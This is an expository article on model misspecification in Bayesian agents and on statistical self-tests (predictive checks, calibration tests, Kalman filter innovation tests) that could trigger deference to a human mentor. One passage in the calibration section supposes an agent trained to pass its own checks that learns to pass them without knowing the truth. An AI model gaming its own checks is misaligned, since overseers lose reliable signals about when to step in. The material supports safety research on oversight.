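# Self-diagnosis of model misspecification as a trigger for deference

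## Why an agent with the wrong hypotheses grows more confident

Model misspecification occurs when a learner works with a fixed set of models and none of them is the process that produces its data. Statisticians have studied it for decades, because nearly every scientific model simplifies. It also matters for artificial agents, because they act on what they learn. An agent that recognised its models were misspecified could hand its decision to a person, but one that didn't might keep acting with growing confidence in a false model. In self-diagnosis, the agent looks for misspecification by examining its own data and predictions.

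### Bayesian updating, realizability and deference

Most of the theory concerns Bayesian agents, which express belief as probability and revise it as data arrive. Such an agent begins with a hypothesis class, the set of models among which it spreads its belief. Each hypothesis gives a probability to every possible run of observations. The class may be a short list or a continuum, such as all possible biases of a coin. The agent's probabilities over the class before it sees data are its prior, and its probabilities afterwards are its posterior. Bayes' rule connects the two:

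posterior(h) = prior(h) × P(data | h) ÷ [sum over every h′ in the class of prior(h′) × P(data | h′)]

The sum in the denominator of Bayes' rule includes only hypotheses in the class, so a hypothesis outside it never enters the calculation. A hypothesis with a prior of zero keeps a posterior of zero whatever the agent observes. Gelman and Shalizi (2010) conclude in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* that a Bayesian agent must already give the truth some probability before it can come to know it.

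Realizability is the assumption that the hypothesis class contains the true process and gives it nonzero prior probability. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), the Bayesian framework has to assume that the class contains the correct hypothesis. This assumption is hard to satisfy for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about because, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out, such an agent cannot hold an exact model of an environment larger than itself. The problem remains even when the class is very large. AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, considers every environment in an extremely broad computable class. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), an environment that contains another AIXI may still fall outside that class, and proofs that assume realizability then no longer apply.

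Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, calls a model misspecified when the data come from a distribution g that differs from the model's distribution p(·; θ) for every value of the parameter θ. Jewson adds that, in practice, the assumptions behind Bayes' rule almost never hold exactly.

Deference is letting a human or another trusted party, here called the mentor, decide or act in the agent's place. A trigger is the rule by which a test result or a belief leads to deference. Many proposed triggers rely on uncertainty. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a person who may switch it off. A robot that is unsure what the person wants has an incentive to leave the switch alone if the person is somewhat rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person's rationality is limited,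 uncertainty is necessary for the robot to leave the switch working.

Work on language-model agents often uses a similar rule. In *ReDAct* (2026), a small model proposes each action, and a larger model takes over the decision if the proposal's uncertainty score exceeds a threshold. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats uncertainty as the signal for when an agent should defer, re-plan, ask or stop. All of these rules rely on an agent being uncertain when its hypotheses are wrong, and statistical theory gives good reason to doubt that it will be.

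### Where belief goes when every hypothesis is false

The classic result is due to the statistician Robert Berk. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that, under certain conditions, the posterior eventually concentrates on a particular set of hypotheses even though none of them is true. These are the hypotheses closest to the truth, where closeness means the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a true distribution q and a hypothesis p over the same outcomes x, the divergence is

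D(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log [q(x) ÷ p(x)]

The Kullback-Leibler divergence between q and p is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. With logarithms to base 2, it is the average extra surprise, in bits per observation, from predicting with p when q is true.

Comparing just two hypotheses, A and B, shows why this result holds. Each new observation x adds log [p_A(x) ÷ p_B(x)] to the log posterior odds of A over B. Over many independent observations, the average addition approaches D(q‖p_B) − D(q‖p_A), where q is the true distribution. The odds therefore move exponentially fast towards whichever hypothesis is closer to q, and the log q(x) terms in the two divergences cancel. Suppose A's divergence from q is 5.0 bits per observation and B's is 5.1. A then gains on B at the same average rate as it would if the divergences were 0 and 0.1, although in that case A would be exactly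 right.

Berk assumed that the observations were independent draws from one distribution, and much of what an agent sees is not like that. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, extended the result to data with complicated dependencies by using the KL divergence rate h(θ), the long-run divergence per time step between the true process and hypothesis θ. Under Shalizi's conditions the posterior density at θ shrinks at the exponential rate h(θ) − h(Θ), where h(Θ) is the smallest rate that the class Θ can attain. The number h(Θ) measures how wrong the class as a whole is, and the formula subtracts it. (The conditions involve the true process as well as the prior, so an agent cannot guarantee them by choosing its prior carefully.)

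How much damage this does depends on the size of h(Θ). In one of Shalizi's examples, the true process is a binary sequence whose 1s always come in blocks of even length, and the hypotheses are Markov chains, models in which the next bit depends on a fixed number of earlier bits. None of these chains matches the process exactly, but long enough chains come arbitrarily close, so h(Θ) is zero. Shalizi also proves that h(Θ) limits how far the agent's predictions can end up from the best possible ones. A misspecified agent can therefore still make excellent predictions, and the damage arises when every hypothesis in its class is poor.

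Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved that the posterior concentrates on the KL-closest points even in model classes too rich to describe with finitely many parameters. For ordinary smooth models, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, found that the posterior approaches a normal curve that is centred on the best-fitting parameter and narrows as data accumulate. This curve can be too narrow or too wide. In their example, the model assumes a variance of 1, and a nominal 95% interval can cover the best-fitting mean almost always or almost never, depending on the true variance.

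Berk noted that several hypotheses may tie for closest to the truth, and gave an example in which the posterior never converges. In a simple case, an agent watches tosses of a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 1/3 or that it is 2/3. Each head doubles the odds in favour of 2/3 and each tail halves them. After 10,000 tosses, the gap between the numbers of heads and tails is typically around 100, so the agent gives odds of about 2^100 to 1 in favour of one hypothesis. The two are equally wrong, and if the tosses continue, the agent will eventually become just as nearly certain of the other.

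White, Bandy and Portone (2026) illustrate the more common behaviour in *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties*. They generated noisy data from a sine wave and fitted a straight line by Bayesian updating, with 15, 50 and then 250 points. The posterior's credible band narrowed each time, around a line that could not follow the curve however much data was added. Jewson observes that the influence of a poor prior fades as the sample grows, while the effect of a misspecified model generally does not.

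### A coin model and a thousand alternating bits

Suppose an agent watches a stream of bits and believes that each one is an independent toss of the same coin. It does not know θ, the probability of a 1, and starts with a uniform prior, which treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. The stream actually alternates 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on for 1,000 bits. None of the coins the agent considers possible would produce this stream except by luck.

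The likelihood of the data under bias θ is θ^500 × (1 − θ)^500, so the posterior is a beta distribution, a standard distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, with both parameters equal to 501. Its mean is exactly 0.5 and its standard deviation is √(1/4,012), or about 0.016. The density at a bias of 0.5 is more than 700 million times the density at 0.6. The agent appears to have learned the bias very precisely.

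Its predictions are nonetheless useless. The next bit is certain, but the agent gives it a probability of 0.5 after an even number of bits. After an odd number, it gives the next bit a lower probability, because it has seen one more 0 than 1 and considers another 0 more likely. It gives the next 1 a probability of 1/3 after the first 0 and 0.4995 after 999 bits. Over the whole stream, the agent accumulates about 1,005 bits of surprise, while a predictor that expects alternation accumulates none.

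The agent cannot detect that the coin model is wrong, because the model's likelihood depends only on how many 0s and 1s have occurred. Any reordering of the same 500 zeros and 500 ones would give the same posterior. The evidence against the model is in the order of the bits, which Bayes' rule discards within this class.

The updating itself is sound. If the agent had assigned a prior probability of 1/1,000 to the hypothesis that the bits strictly alternate, starting with 0, the odds would favour alternation by nearly 3 to 1 after ten bits and by almost 3,900 to 1 after twenty. *Embedded Agency* describes a general guarantee that a Bayesian agent's total surprise exceeds that of any hypothesis in its class by at most the logarithm of one over that hypothesis's prior probability, which is about 10 bits for the alternation hypothesis. The guarantee holds even without realizability, but it compares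 the agent only with members of the class. The best member of the plain coin class is the fair coin, which itself incurs 1,000 bits of surprise.

Whether the error matters depends on the agent's task. If the agent only needed the long-run share of 1s, its answer of 0.5 would be correct. Gelman and Shalizi likewise note that in statistical practice, the effect of misspecification on the quantity of interest ranges from none to profound. The effect is profound for an agent that has to bet on the next bit.

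### Doubt within the class and error of the class

Researchers on machine learning commonly divide predictive uncertainty into two parts. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness of the process itself, which no amount of data removes. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the learner's ignorance. A standard calculation for a prediction y is

variance of y = average over θ of [variance of y given θ] + variance over θ of [mean of y given θ]

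with the posterior supplying the weights on θ. The usual reading takes the average as the aleatoric part and the variance over θ as the epistemic part. Applied to the alternating bits, the formula gives these figures:

| Bits seen | Standard deviation of the bias | Epistemic part | Aleatoric part | True randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.289 | 0.0833 | 0.1667 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.139 | 0.0192 | 0.2308 | 0 |
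| 100 | 0.049 | 0.0024 | 0.2476 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.0002 | 0.2498 | 0 |

The total stays at 0.25 as the data accumulate, but the agent reclassifies almost all of it as chance, even though nothing in the stream is random. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position* that popular methods share this fault, because they count a model's systematic error as noise and leave it out of the epistemic estimate. They trained an ensemble of neural networks on synthetic data with a region that was nearly free of noise but hard to fit. In that region the networks were systematically wrong, the estimated noise was too high and the epistemic estimate stayed low.

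Now suppose the agent defers to its mentor whenever the standard deviation of its posterior exceeds 0.05. It asks for help at the start and stops after about a hundred bits, having learned nothing useful. The trigger does not fire again, because the posterior standard deviation measures disagreement among the hypotheses that still have weight, and all of those put the coin's bias near 0.5. The agent's calculation has no term for the possibility that they are all wrong. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) treats such error as a separate category because it persists even with infinite data and perfect training, and only a larger hypothesis class or different modelling assumptions can reduce it.

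A trigger based on total uncertainty would work for the alternating stream but not in general. On that stream, the agent gives the next bit a probability of 0.5, the most uncertain forecast possible for one bit, so it would defer at every step, as it should. However, it would also defer at every toss of a fair coin, where the mentor can do no better than the agent. On other streams, it would fail to defer when it should. Suppose every thousandth bit is 0 and all the rest are 1. After the first 999 bits, the coin agent gives the next bit a probability of 1,000/1,001 of being 1. Its total and posterior uncertainty are both tiny, but the next bit is 0.

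Giving each observation less weight does not help much either. Jewson reviews methods that do this by raising the likelihood to a power below 1. With a power of one half, the coin agent's standard deviation after 1,000 bits rises from 0.016 to 0.022, and its forecast remains 0.5. White and colleagues note that these posteriors still contract as data accumulate. They prefer methods that fit the spread of the predictions directly to the data, which makes the forecasts of a given class reflect uncertainty better but does not add the missing hypothesis.

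Jiménez and colleagues argue that large neural networks still have systematic error, even though they can represent almost any function. They accept that the error from a limited function class vanishes in principle, but argue that training on finite data with regularisation, which favours simple solutions, introduces its own. They advise treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds and assessing a model's bias separately, through held-out data or people who know the domain.

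Proposals for handling this gap fall into three groups. Some want the agent to compare its predictions with what happens and hand over control when its model fails. It could do this with predictive checks, for instance, which compare the observed data with data generated by the model. Others would have the agent give some prior probability to a catch-all hypothesis that none of its listed models is true. The most sceptical hold that an agent cannot find every such error from its own data, because two environments can look the same until the moment they differ, so people must rely on checks from outside the agent.

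## The case for self-testing: predictive checks and calibration

An agent that can update by Bayes' rule can usually also compute how probable its observations were under its own model. If they were very improbable, it can stop trusting the model and call its mentor, even if it doesn't know what the right model is.

Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996), in *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*, disagree with statisticians who would reject a model only when they have a better one. They point out that a shopper can refuse a defective product even if the shop sells no other. One of their examples is a brain scan that sorted gamma-ray counts into 22,464 bins. The best image their model allowed had a total squared error, scaled by the expected noise, of about 30,000. Under a correct model, that error would almost never exceed 23,000, so they rejected the model,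 although they could only list possible causes of the poor fit.

### Prior predictive checks

The statistician George Box proposed the basic method in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980), which splits a model into a part for estimating parameters and a part for criticising the model. Box (1982), in *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics*, gives the formulas. Let A stand for all the model's assumptions, including the prior. Before any data arrive, the model gives each possible data set y the probability

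p(y | A) = ∫ p(y | θ, A) p(θ | A) dθ

This is the denominator of Bayes' rule, which an agent normally uses only to make its posterior sum to one. Box argues that the posterior carries no information about whether the model is adequate, and that this number does. After observing data y_d, the agent computes

α = Pr{ p(Y | A) ≤ p(y_d | A) }

where Y is a data set drawn from the model. The result is the probability that the model would produce data at least as improbable as the data observed. In Box's example, the prior for a success rate has a mean of 0.2 and carries as much weight as 20 earlier trials. Three successes in ten new trials give an α of about 0.49, which is no cause for concern. Eight successes would give about 0.001.

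Bailey and Box (1980), in *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism*, hold that an investigator should estimate parameters only after predictive checks have failed to discredit the model. An agent following this rule would check its model first, act on the posterior only if the model passes, and otherwise defer.

Bailey and Box add that the overall check does not show what is wrong, and they recommend checks on particular features of the data. They also warn that the predictive distribution is hard to interpret for binomial data when prior knowledge is vague. The thousand alternating bits illustrate both points. With a uniform prior, the coin model gives every count of 1s from 0 to 1,000 the same probability and splits it equally among the sequences with that count. More sequences have a count of 500 than any other, so each of them is among the least probable. The overall check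 therefore gives an α of 1/1,001, which signals a problem. But it would give the same value for any sequence of 500 zeros and 500 ones, including one that came from tossing a fair coin.

Prior predictive checks also depend heavily on the prior. Gelman and colleagues consider 100 observations from a normal distribution with a variance of 1 and an unknown mean, which has a uniform prior from −100,000 to 100,000. The observations average 5.1, and their largest absolute value is 8.1. Under this prior, the largest absolute value would typically be in the tens of thousands, so 8.1 looks extraordinary. But the analyst chose the wide prior only to express ignorance, and after 100 observations it has almost no effect on the estimate of the mean.

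### Posterior predictive checks

A posterior predictive check compares the data with what the model predicts after learning from them. Rubin (1984), in *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician*, argued that Bayesians should add frequency calculations to their tools, and defined the p-value that Gelman and colleagues later generalised. It uses a discrepancy D(y, θ), a number that measures some feature of the data and may also depend on the parameters:

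p = Pr{ D(y_rep, θ) ≥ D(y_obs, θ) | y_obs }

Here y_obs is the observed data and y_rep is a replicated data set, one the model might produce if someone repeated the experiment. The agent estimates p by simulation:

1. Choose a discrepancy D.
2. Draw a value of θ from the posterior.
3. Simulate a replicated data set of the same size from the model with that θ.
4. Compute D for the observed data and for the replicated data, using the same θ.
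5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the replicated data have the larger D, counting ties.

In the example with the normal distribution, 149 of 1,000 replicated data sets had a largest value above 8.1. The p-value is 15%, so the observed value is somewhat high but unremarkable.

For the alternating bits, the coin agent's posterior is so close to a fair coin that the table uses the fair coin's predictions instead. It compares them with the alternating stream and with a second stream that repeats 0, 0, 1, 1. Each prediction has a standard deviation of 15.8.

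| Statistic | Fair coin's prediction | Stream 0, 1, 0, 1… | Stream 0, 0, 1, 1… |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of 1s | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Switches between neighbouring bits | 499.5 | 999 | 499 |
| Bits that differ from the bit two places earlier | 499 | 0 | 998 |

The alternating stream passes the check on the number of 1s but fails the check on switches by about 32 standard deviations. The agent has less than one chance in 10^300 of simulating a stream with as many switches. It would not need a thousand bits to detect this, because the p-value is already about one in 700,000 after 20. The second stream is just as predictable, but it passes both checks and fails only when the agent compares bits two places apart.

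Total surprise, the sum of −log₂ of the probability the model gave to each observation, cannot be used to detect that a fair-coin model is wrong, although it is a natural all-purpose statistic. A fair coin gives every sequence of 1,000 bits the same probability and therefore the same total surprise.

A check can therefore detect only what its statistic measures. Gelman and colleagues would choose the statistic according to the model's purpose, since with enough data some check will reject almost any model. In one of their examples, models that fit a sample's total badly also estimate the population's total badly, but they can estimate its median very well. By the same reasoning, the coin agent needs to check the order of the bits only if it has to bet on the next bit.

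Checks also catch some errors too late. In the stream where only every thousandth bit is 0, the first 0 would trigger most checks, but by then the coin agent has already bet on a 1.

### Using the data twice

The check on the number of 1s was bound to pass because it used the same data to fit the parameter and to test it. If 900 of the 1,000 bits had been 1s, the posterior would have centred near 0.9, the replicated streams would have contained about 900 ones, and the p-value would again have been about one half.

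*Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values* (Hjort, Dahl and Steinbakk, 2005) works out the p-value for normal data with an unknown mean and a normal prior, using the distance between the sample mean and the true mean as the discrepancy. As the sample grows or the prior widens, the p-value approaches one half whatever the data are. With ten observations of standard deviation 1 and a prior of standard deviation 5, it is already close to one half over a wide range of sample means.

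If a p-value is uniformly distributed when the model is correct, a trigger set at 0.01 gives a false alarm 1% of the time. Posterior predictive p-values tend to cluster around one half, so the same trigger gives fewer false alarms but misses many real faults. Statisticians call such a test conservative. Hjort and colleagues cite a case in which the p-value was 0.409 even though the data clashed badly with the model.

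Flexible models make the problem worse. Gelman and colleagues describe a linear model with 200 parameters and 250 data points whose best fit has a scaled squared error of 80, where 50 is expected. In a classical test, this error is three standard deviations above the expected value. The posterior predictive version compares the data with the whole posterior instead of the best fit, which raises the standard deviation from 10 to 30, so the same error is only one standard deviation too high. They suggest that the lack of fit may not harm practical conclusions. That may be so, but the posterior predictive check would rarely alert an agent with a model this flexible to misspecification.

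Gelman does not think the p-values need correcting. In *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks* (2014), he says that such a p-value is simply the probability that replicated data will be more extreme than the observed data, and that he prefers to check models with graphs anyway. In remarks published in Error Statistics' *Gelman at the PSA* (2016), he adds that low power only means the model fits the feature being checked almost automatically. This is a reasonable answer for a statistician interpreting a plot, but an automatic trigger has to compare a number with a threshold, and setting that threshold sensibly requires knowing how often a correct model would cross it.

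Hjort and colleagues calibrate the posterior predictive p-value by simulation. They draw many data sets from the prior and the model, compute the p-value for each, and report the share that are at or below the observed one. This share is uniformly distributed by construction when the model and prior are correct. The method takes a lot of computation, since a thousand simulated data sets require a thousand new posteriors, and it makes the check depend on the prior again.

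A held-out check is simpler. The agent fits its model to one part of the data and tests it on the rest, which had no influence on the posterior. Suppose it has 100 normal observations with a variance of 1 and a vague prior on the mean. A check of the overall mean on the full data gives a p-value of one half, whatever the data are. If the agent fits only the first 50, the model predicts the mean of the other 50 with a standard deviation of 0.2. A difference of 1 between the means of the two halves is then five standard deviations, and the model clearly fails the check.

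Splitting the data leaves less to learn from, and it is difficult when observations depend on each other, as *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (Liu, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) notes for measurements of earthquake waves. It also doesn't help if the statistic is badly chosen. An agent that fits the coin model to the first half of the alternating stream predicts 250 ones in the second half and finds 250, so the check misses the alternation.

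If an agent records a forecast before each observation, it can use that observation as held-out data. Engineers test Kalman filters this way, using the normalised innovation squared. An agent that checks after every observation also needs a test that accounts for repeated checks.

### Calibration and forecasters who know nothing

A series of forecasts can also be tested for calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time, and so on for every other probability. The test is to group similar forecasts and compare the average forecast in each group with how often the events happened.

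The coin agent is very well calibrated overall on the alternating stream. In 996 of its 1,000 forecasts, it puts the probability of a 1 between 0.45 and 0.55, and 49.8% of those bits are 1s. The same forecasts are badly miscalibrated when grouped by the previous bit, because a 1 follows every 0 and a 0 follows every 1.

For numerical quantities, the usual tool is the probability integral transform. If F is the forecast's cumulative distribution function and y is the outcome, the transform is u = F(y), the probability the forecast gave to outcomes no higher than y. When the forecasts are right, the values of u are spread evenly between 0 and 1. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (Dax, Heimel and Louppe, 2026) explains that the values pile up near 0 and 1 when forecasts are too narrow, and near 0.5 when they are too wide. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov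 statistic, the largest gap between the observed cumulative distribution of u and the uniform one, measures the overall calibration error.

For forecasts made one after another, the values of u should also be independent. The alternating stream fails this second requirement. If each 0 becomes a random value between 0 and 0.5 and each 1 a random value between 0.5 and 1, the values are evenly spread, but they jump from one half of the range to the other at every step.

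Dax and colleagues describe a starker failure in simulation-based inference, where a neural network learns to estimate the parameters of a simulator. Researchers test the network's calibration by drawing parameters from the prior, simulating data from them, and checking whether the network's posteriors cover the true values as often as they should. A network that ignores the data and always returns the prior passes this test perfectly. Because the simulator produces the test data, the test also cannot show that the simulator misrepresents the world.

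In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about a process can pass a calibration test on every possible sequence of outcomes, with probability as close to 1 as desired, given enough forecasts. The forecaster has to randomise, because an adversary could make any fixed forecasting rule fail by producing a 1 whenever the forecast was below one half and a 0 otherwise. If the forecaster draws each forecast partly at random, the adversary has to choose the outcome without knowing the draw.

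The economist Alvaro Sandroni extended the result in 2003 to every test that runs for a fixed number of periods and almost always passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. A forecaster who knew nature's strategy could almost always pass by announcing the true probabilities. The minimax theorem then implies that a single randomised strategy almost always passes, whatever nature does.

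The theorems concern a forecaster that sets out to pass a known test, but an ordinary Bayesian agent reports what its model implies. The results therefore give no reason to think that a wrong model will usually pass. They would matter more for an agent whose training rewarded it for passing its own checks, since training might then produce the strategy that Sandroni proved exists.

Some tests also fall outside Sandroni's conditions. In 2009 Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni constructed a test that accepts the true process and that ignorant forecasters cannot reliably pass. But it requires a complete theory in advance and has no fixed end date, so an agent that needs a verdict before its next action cannot use it.

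Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed in 2008 that comparing two forecasters is much easier than testing one alone. If one of them knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify which one within a fixed time. This helps with deference, because a mentor could make forecasts alongside the agent, but the agent would no longer be testing itself.

### A test without a chosen statistic

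Liu and colleagues avoid both held-out data and a hand-picked feature of the data by fitting the same model in two ways. The ordinary posterior is the distribution Q over parameters that minimises

−Σ ∫ log p_θ(y_i) dQ(θ) + KL(Q‖prior)

where the sum is over the observations and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Their alternative, the predictively oriented posterior, minimises

−Σ log ∫ p_θ(y_i) dQ(θ) + KL(Q‖prior)

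The two differ only in the order of the logarithm and the integral. The ordinary posterior scores each parameter value separately, while the alternative scores the blended forecast of all the values. If one parameter value is correct, both should settle on it as data accumulate. If none is, a blend may predict better than any single value, in which case the alternative stays spread out while the ordinary posterior narrows.

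The test measures the average distance between the two sets of predictions. It then repeatedly simulates new data from the fitted model and recomputes the distance, to estimate how large it would be if the model were correct. Variational gradient descent, which moves a set of parameter values step by step towards a solution, computes both posteriors with almost the same code.

Liu and colleagues tried the test on three regression problems with known answers. They fitted a single coefficient where the true coefficient varied from point to point, an S-shaped curve to points scattered evenly over two squares, and a straight line to data with a quadratic term. In all three, the distance fell far into the tail of the simulated values. The test became more powerful with more data and less powerful with more parameters. Their proof that it has the right false-alarm rate covers only models linear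 in their parameters and relies on a condition they have not yet established.

They also simulated a seismic survey in which 16 sensors recorded 256 travel times and the model estimated wave speed in 441 cells. The formal test would have taken too much computing, so they compared maps of the two posteriors by eye. The maps were almost identical when the model had the right sensor positions and clearly different when it had the wrong ones. With the wrong positions, the ordinary posterior was overconfident near the sensors. The whole procedure took only twice as much computing as the ordinary analysis. However, an agent would need a rule for how different the maps must be before it could use this comparison to decide when to defer.

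The test would miss the alternating pattern in the bits. A blend of coins with different biases gives the same prediction for a single bit as one coin with the average bias, so both posteriors forecast 0.5 and the distance between them is zero. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method, unlike a posterior predictive check, assumes that observations are independent given the parameters and inputs. The test can find errors that blending the existing hypotheses would partly repair, but blending coins would not repair the error about the order of the bits.

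### What a failed check means

Dax and colleagues call posterior predictive checks one of the few diagnostics that respond to a wrong simulator, since they compare its output with real observations. But a failed check doesn't show whether the simulator or the inference is at fault. A neural network may, for example, return a poor posterior for data unlike anything in its training, and the check could then fail even if the simulator were fine.

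Which fault produced a bad posterior hardly affects the decision to defer, because the agent should not act on it either way, but it does affect what the mentor does next. Faulty inference calls for a better calculation with the same hypotheses, and Dax and colleagues note that methods which evaluate the likelihood directly can be more robust to unusual data. If the posterior is exact and the check still fails, as with the coin agent and its 999 switches, more computing will not help and the mentor has to supply a new hypothesis.

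## Innovation tests in Kalman filters

A Kalman filter estimates a changing quantity, such as a spacecraft's position and speed, from noisy measurements. Rudolf Kalman published the method in 1960. It was an early example of a machine that gives an uncertainty with every estimate, and engineers who used it to track spacecraft soon found that this uncertainty could be badly wrong.

The Kalman filter is a Bayesian agent with a narrow hypothesis class. It maintains a probability distribution over the possible states of the system it tracks, but it assumes a law of motion, a sensor model, and the levels of process and measurement noise, any of which may be wrong.

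### Predict, measure, update

The filter stores an estimate x̂ and a covariance P, which is simply the variance of the error when the state is a single number. It repeats three steps:

1. **Predict.** The filter moves the estimate forward using the law of motion F. It adds the process noise Q, which stands for disturbances that F leaves out.

   x̂⁻ = F x̂  and  P⁻ = F P Fᵀ + Q

2. **Measure.** It compares the measurement z with its forecast. H converts a state into the expected sensor reading, and R is the covariance of the sensor's noise.

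   ν = z − H x̂⁻  and  S = H P⁻ Hᵀ + R

3. **Update.** It corrects the estimate and reduces the covariance.

   K = P⁻ Hᵀ S⁻¹,  x̂ = x̂⁻ + K ν  and  P = (I − K H) P⁻

The difference ν is the innovation, and S is its predicted covariance. The gain K sets how much of the innovation enters the estimate. If the state is one number that the sensor measures directly, K is P⁻ ÷ (P⁻ + R), so the estimate barely changes when P⁻ is much smaller than R.

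The measurement z affects only the innovation ν and the state estimate x̂. The filter calculates the state covariance P, the innovation covariance S and the gain K from its assumptions alone, so it could calculate all their future values before the first measurement. P would be the same whether the innovations were tiny or enormous.

### How a filter diverges

In their filtering textbook, Anderson and Moore (1979) say that a filter diverges when the error covariance it reports stays bounded while its actual error becomes far larger or grows without limit. In their example, the filter assumes that a quantity never changes, so it sets Q to zero. The initial variance and the measurement noise variance are both 1. After n measurements, the filter reports a variance of 1/(n + 1) and gives the next measurement a gain of 1/(n + 2).

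Suppose the quantity actually takes a random step of variance 1 between measurements. After 100 measurements, the filter reports a standard deviation of 0.10, but its actual error has a standard deviation of about 5.8. It gives the next measurement a weight of less than 1%. With Q set correctly to 1, the weight would settle at about 62% and the standard deviation of the error at about 0.79.

Orbit determination often met these conditions. Jazwinski and Bailie explain in *Adaptive Filtering* (1967) that very precise tracking data quickly reduce the filter's uncertainty until small errors in the modelled forces matter, and the innovations then start to grow. They remark that the optimal filter often fails at orbit determination. Torroglosa describes the same pattern in *Filtering Theory Applied to Orbit Determination* (1973), which used real tracking data from three satellites. Without process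 noise, the error grows while the reported covariance keeps shrinking, and the innovations become clearly biased.

*Suboptimal Filtering* (Jazwinski, Schmidt and colleagues, 1968) explains why a wrong model of the forces is hard to detect over a short stretch of data. The filter can fit almost any short path by adjusting its estimates of the starting position and velocity. The assumed forces affect the path only through terms that grow with the square of the elapsed time or faster.

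Assuming too much noise is a partial safeguard. Nishimura (1970), in *Modeling Errors in Kalman Filters*, proved that if a filter overstates the initial uncertainty, the process noise and the measurement noise, its reported covariance is an upper bound on the actual one. If it understates all three, the reported covariance is too small. Both results require the law of motion and the sensor model to be exactly right. Fitzgerald (1971), in *Divergence of the Kalman filter*, showed that when they are not, the mean-square error can grow without bound, and that raising the assumed process noise may or may not correct this.

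### Testing the size of the innovations

If the filter's model is right, each innovation comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance S. Dividing by the matrix square root of S turns the m components of the innovation into m independent standard normal variables. The sum of their squares is the normalised innovation squared, or NIS:

NIS = νᵀ S⁻¹ ν

This sum follows a chi-square distribution with m degrees of freedom and has a mean of m. For a single measurement, it should lie between 0.001 and 5.02 95% of the time. Larger values suggest that the filter is overconfident, and too many very small ones suggest that it assumes too much noise. Innovations at different times are also independent under a correct model, so the sum over k steps follows a chi-square distribution with mk degrees of freedom. For five steps with one measurement each, the 95% limits are 0.83 and 12.83.

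In the example where the filter wrongly treats a quantity as constant, the NIS exceeds 5.02 about 31% of the time at the 11th measurement and about 70% of the time at the 101st, compared with 2.5% for a correct filter. The NIS therefore gives early evidence of divergence, even though the filter's own covariance never reflects it.

Piché (2014), in *Online tests of Kalman filter consistency*, proves that the NIS test is a prior predictive check of the kind Box proposed, with the filter's prediction serving as the prior. The predictive density is normal and falls as the NIS rises, so the measurements at least as improbable as the observed one are those with at least as large a NIS. Box's α is therefore the upper-tail probability of the observed NIS under the chi-square distribution. A vague prior can distort Box's check, but in a filter this matters only at the start, because each later prior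 is a forecast based on earlier measurements.

Piché derives the same test in two other ways. One uses the residual, the difference between the measurement and the updated estimate. The other treats the scale of the measurement noise as unknown and checks whether the value the filter assumes lies in the tail of the resulting posterior.

Piché also tried a posterior predictive version, which compares the measurement with the filter's estimate after the update. In his simulations, a filter used position measurements to track a moving object's position and speed for 100 steps. The filter always assumed a noise level of 1 for both the motion and the sensor, while the true levels varied. The table gives the share of steps at which each test raised an alarm.

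| True noise levels | NIS, one step | NIS, five steps | Posterior version, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 1, as assumed | 5% | 2% | 59% |
| Process noise 10 | 27% | 63% | 13% |
| Measurement noise 10 | 29% | 66% | 11% |
| Process noise 0.1 | 2% | 2% | 91% |
| Measurement noise 0.1 | 3% | 14% | 99% |

Testing the normalized innovation squared (NIS) at a single step flagged fewer than a third of steps, even when the true noise was ten times what the filter assumed. Summing NIS over five steps roughly doubled that rate. But an agent that expected alarms on 5% of steps and saw them on 27% would notice the excess within a few dozen steps.

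The 59% false alarm rate comes from using each measurement twice, first to update the estimate and then to test it. In this example, a correct filter moves its position estimate three quarters of the way to each new measurement, and the posterior statistic settles at one seventh of the NIS. Five-step sums therefore fall below the lower limit of 0.83 more than half the time. The same shrinkage explains most of the posterior version's apparent success in detecting noise that is smaller than assumed.

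Piché then gave the filter five sensors, each measuring the same position. The one-step NIS test flagged 95% of steps when the sensors were noisier than assumed, but only 28% when the process noise was larger than assumed. Excess sensor noise shows up at once as disagreement among the five readings. An unexpected movement shifts all five readings together, so the extra sensors do little to help detect it. Underestimating process noise is the kind of error that leads to divergence.

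### Testing the order of the innovations

The NIS measures how large the innovations are but not how they relate to each other. If the model is right, the innovations form a white sequence, meaning that none of them helps to predict any other. For N innovations of a single measurement, the sample correlation at a lag of j steps is

r_j = Σ ν_i ν_{i−j} ÷ Σ ν_i²

In a white sequence, about 95% of these correlations fall within ±1.96 ÷ √N, which is about ±0.2 for 100 innovations.

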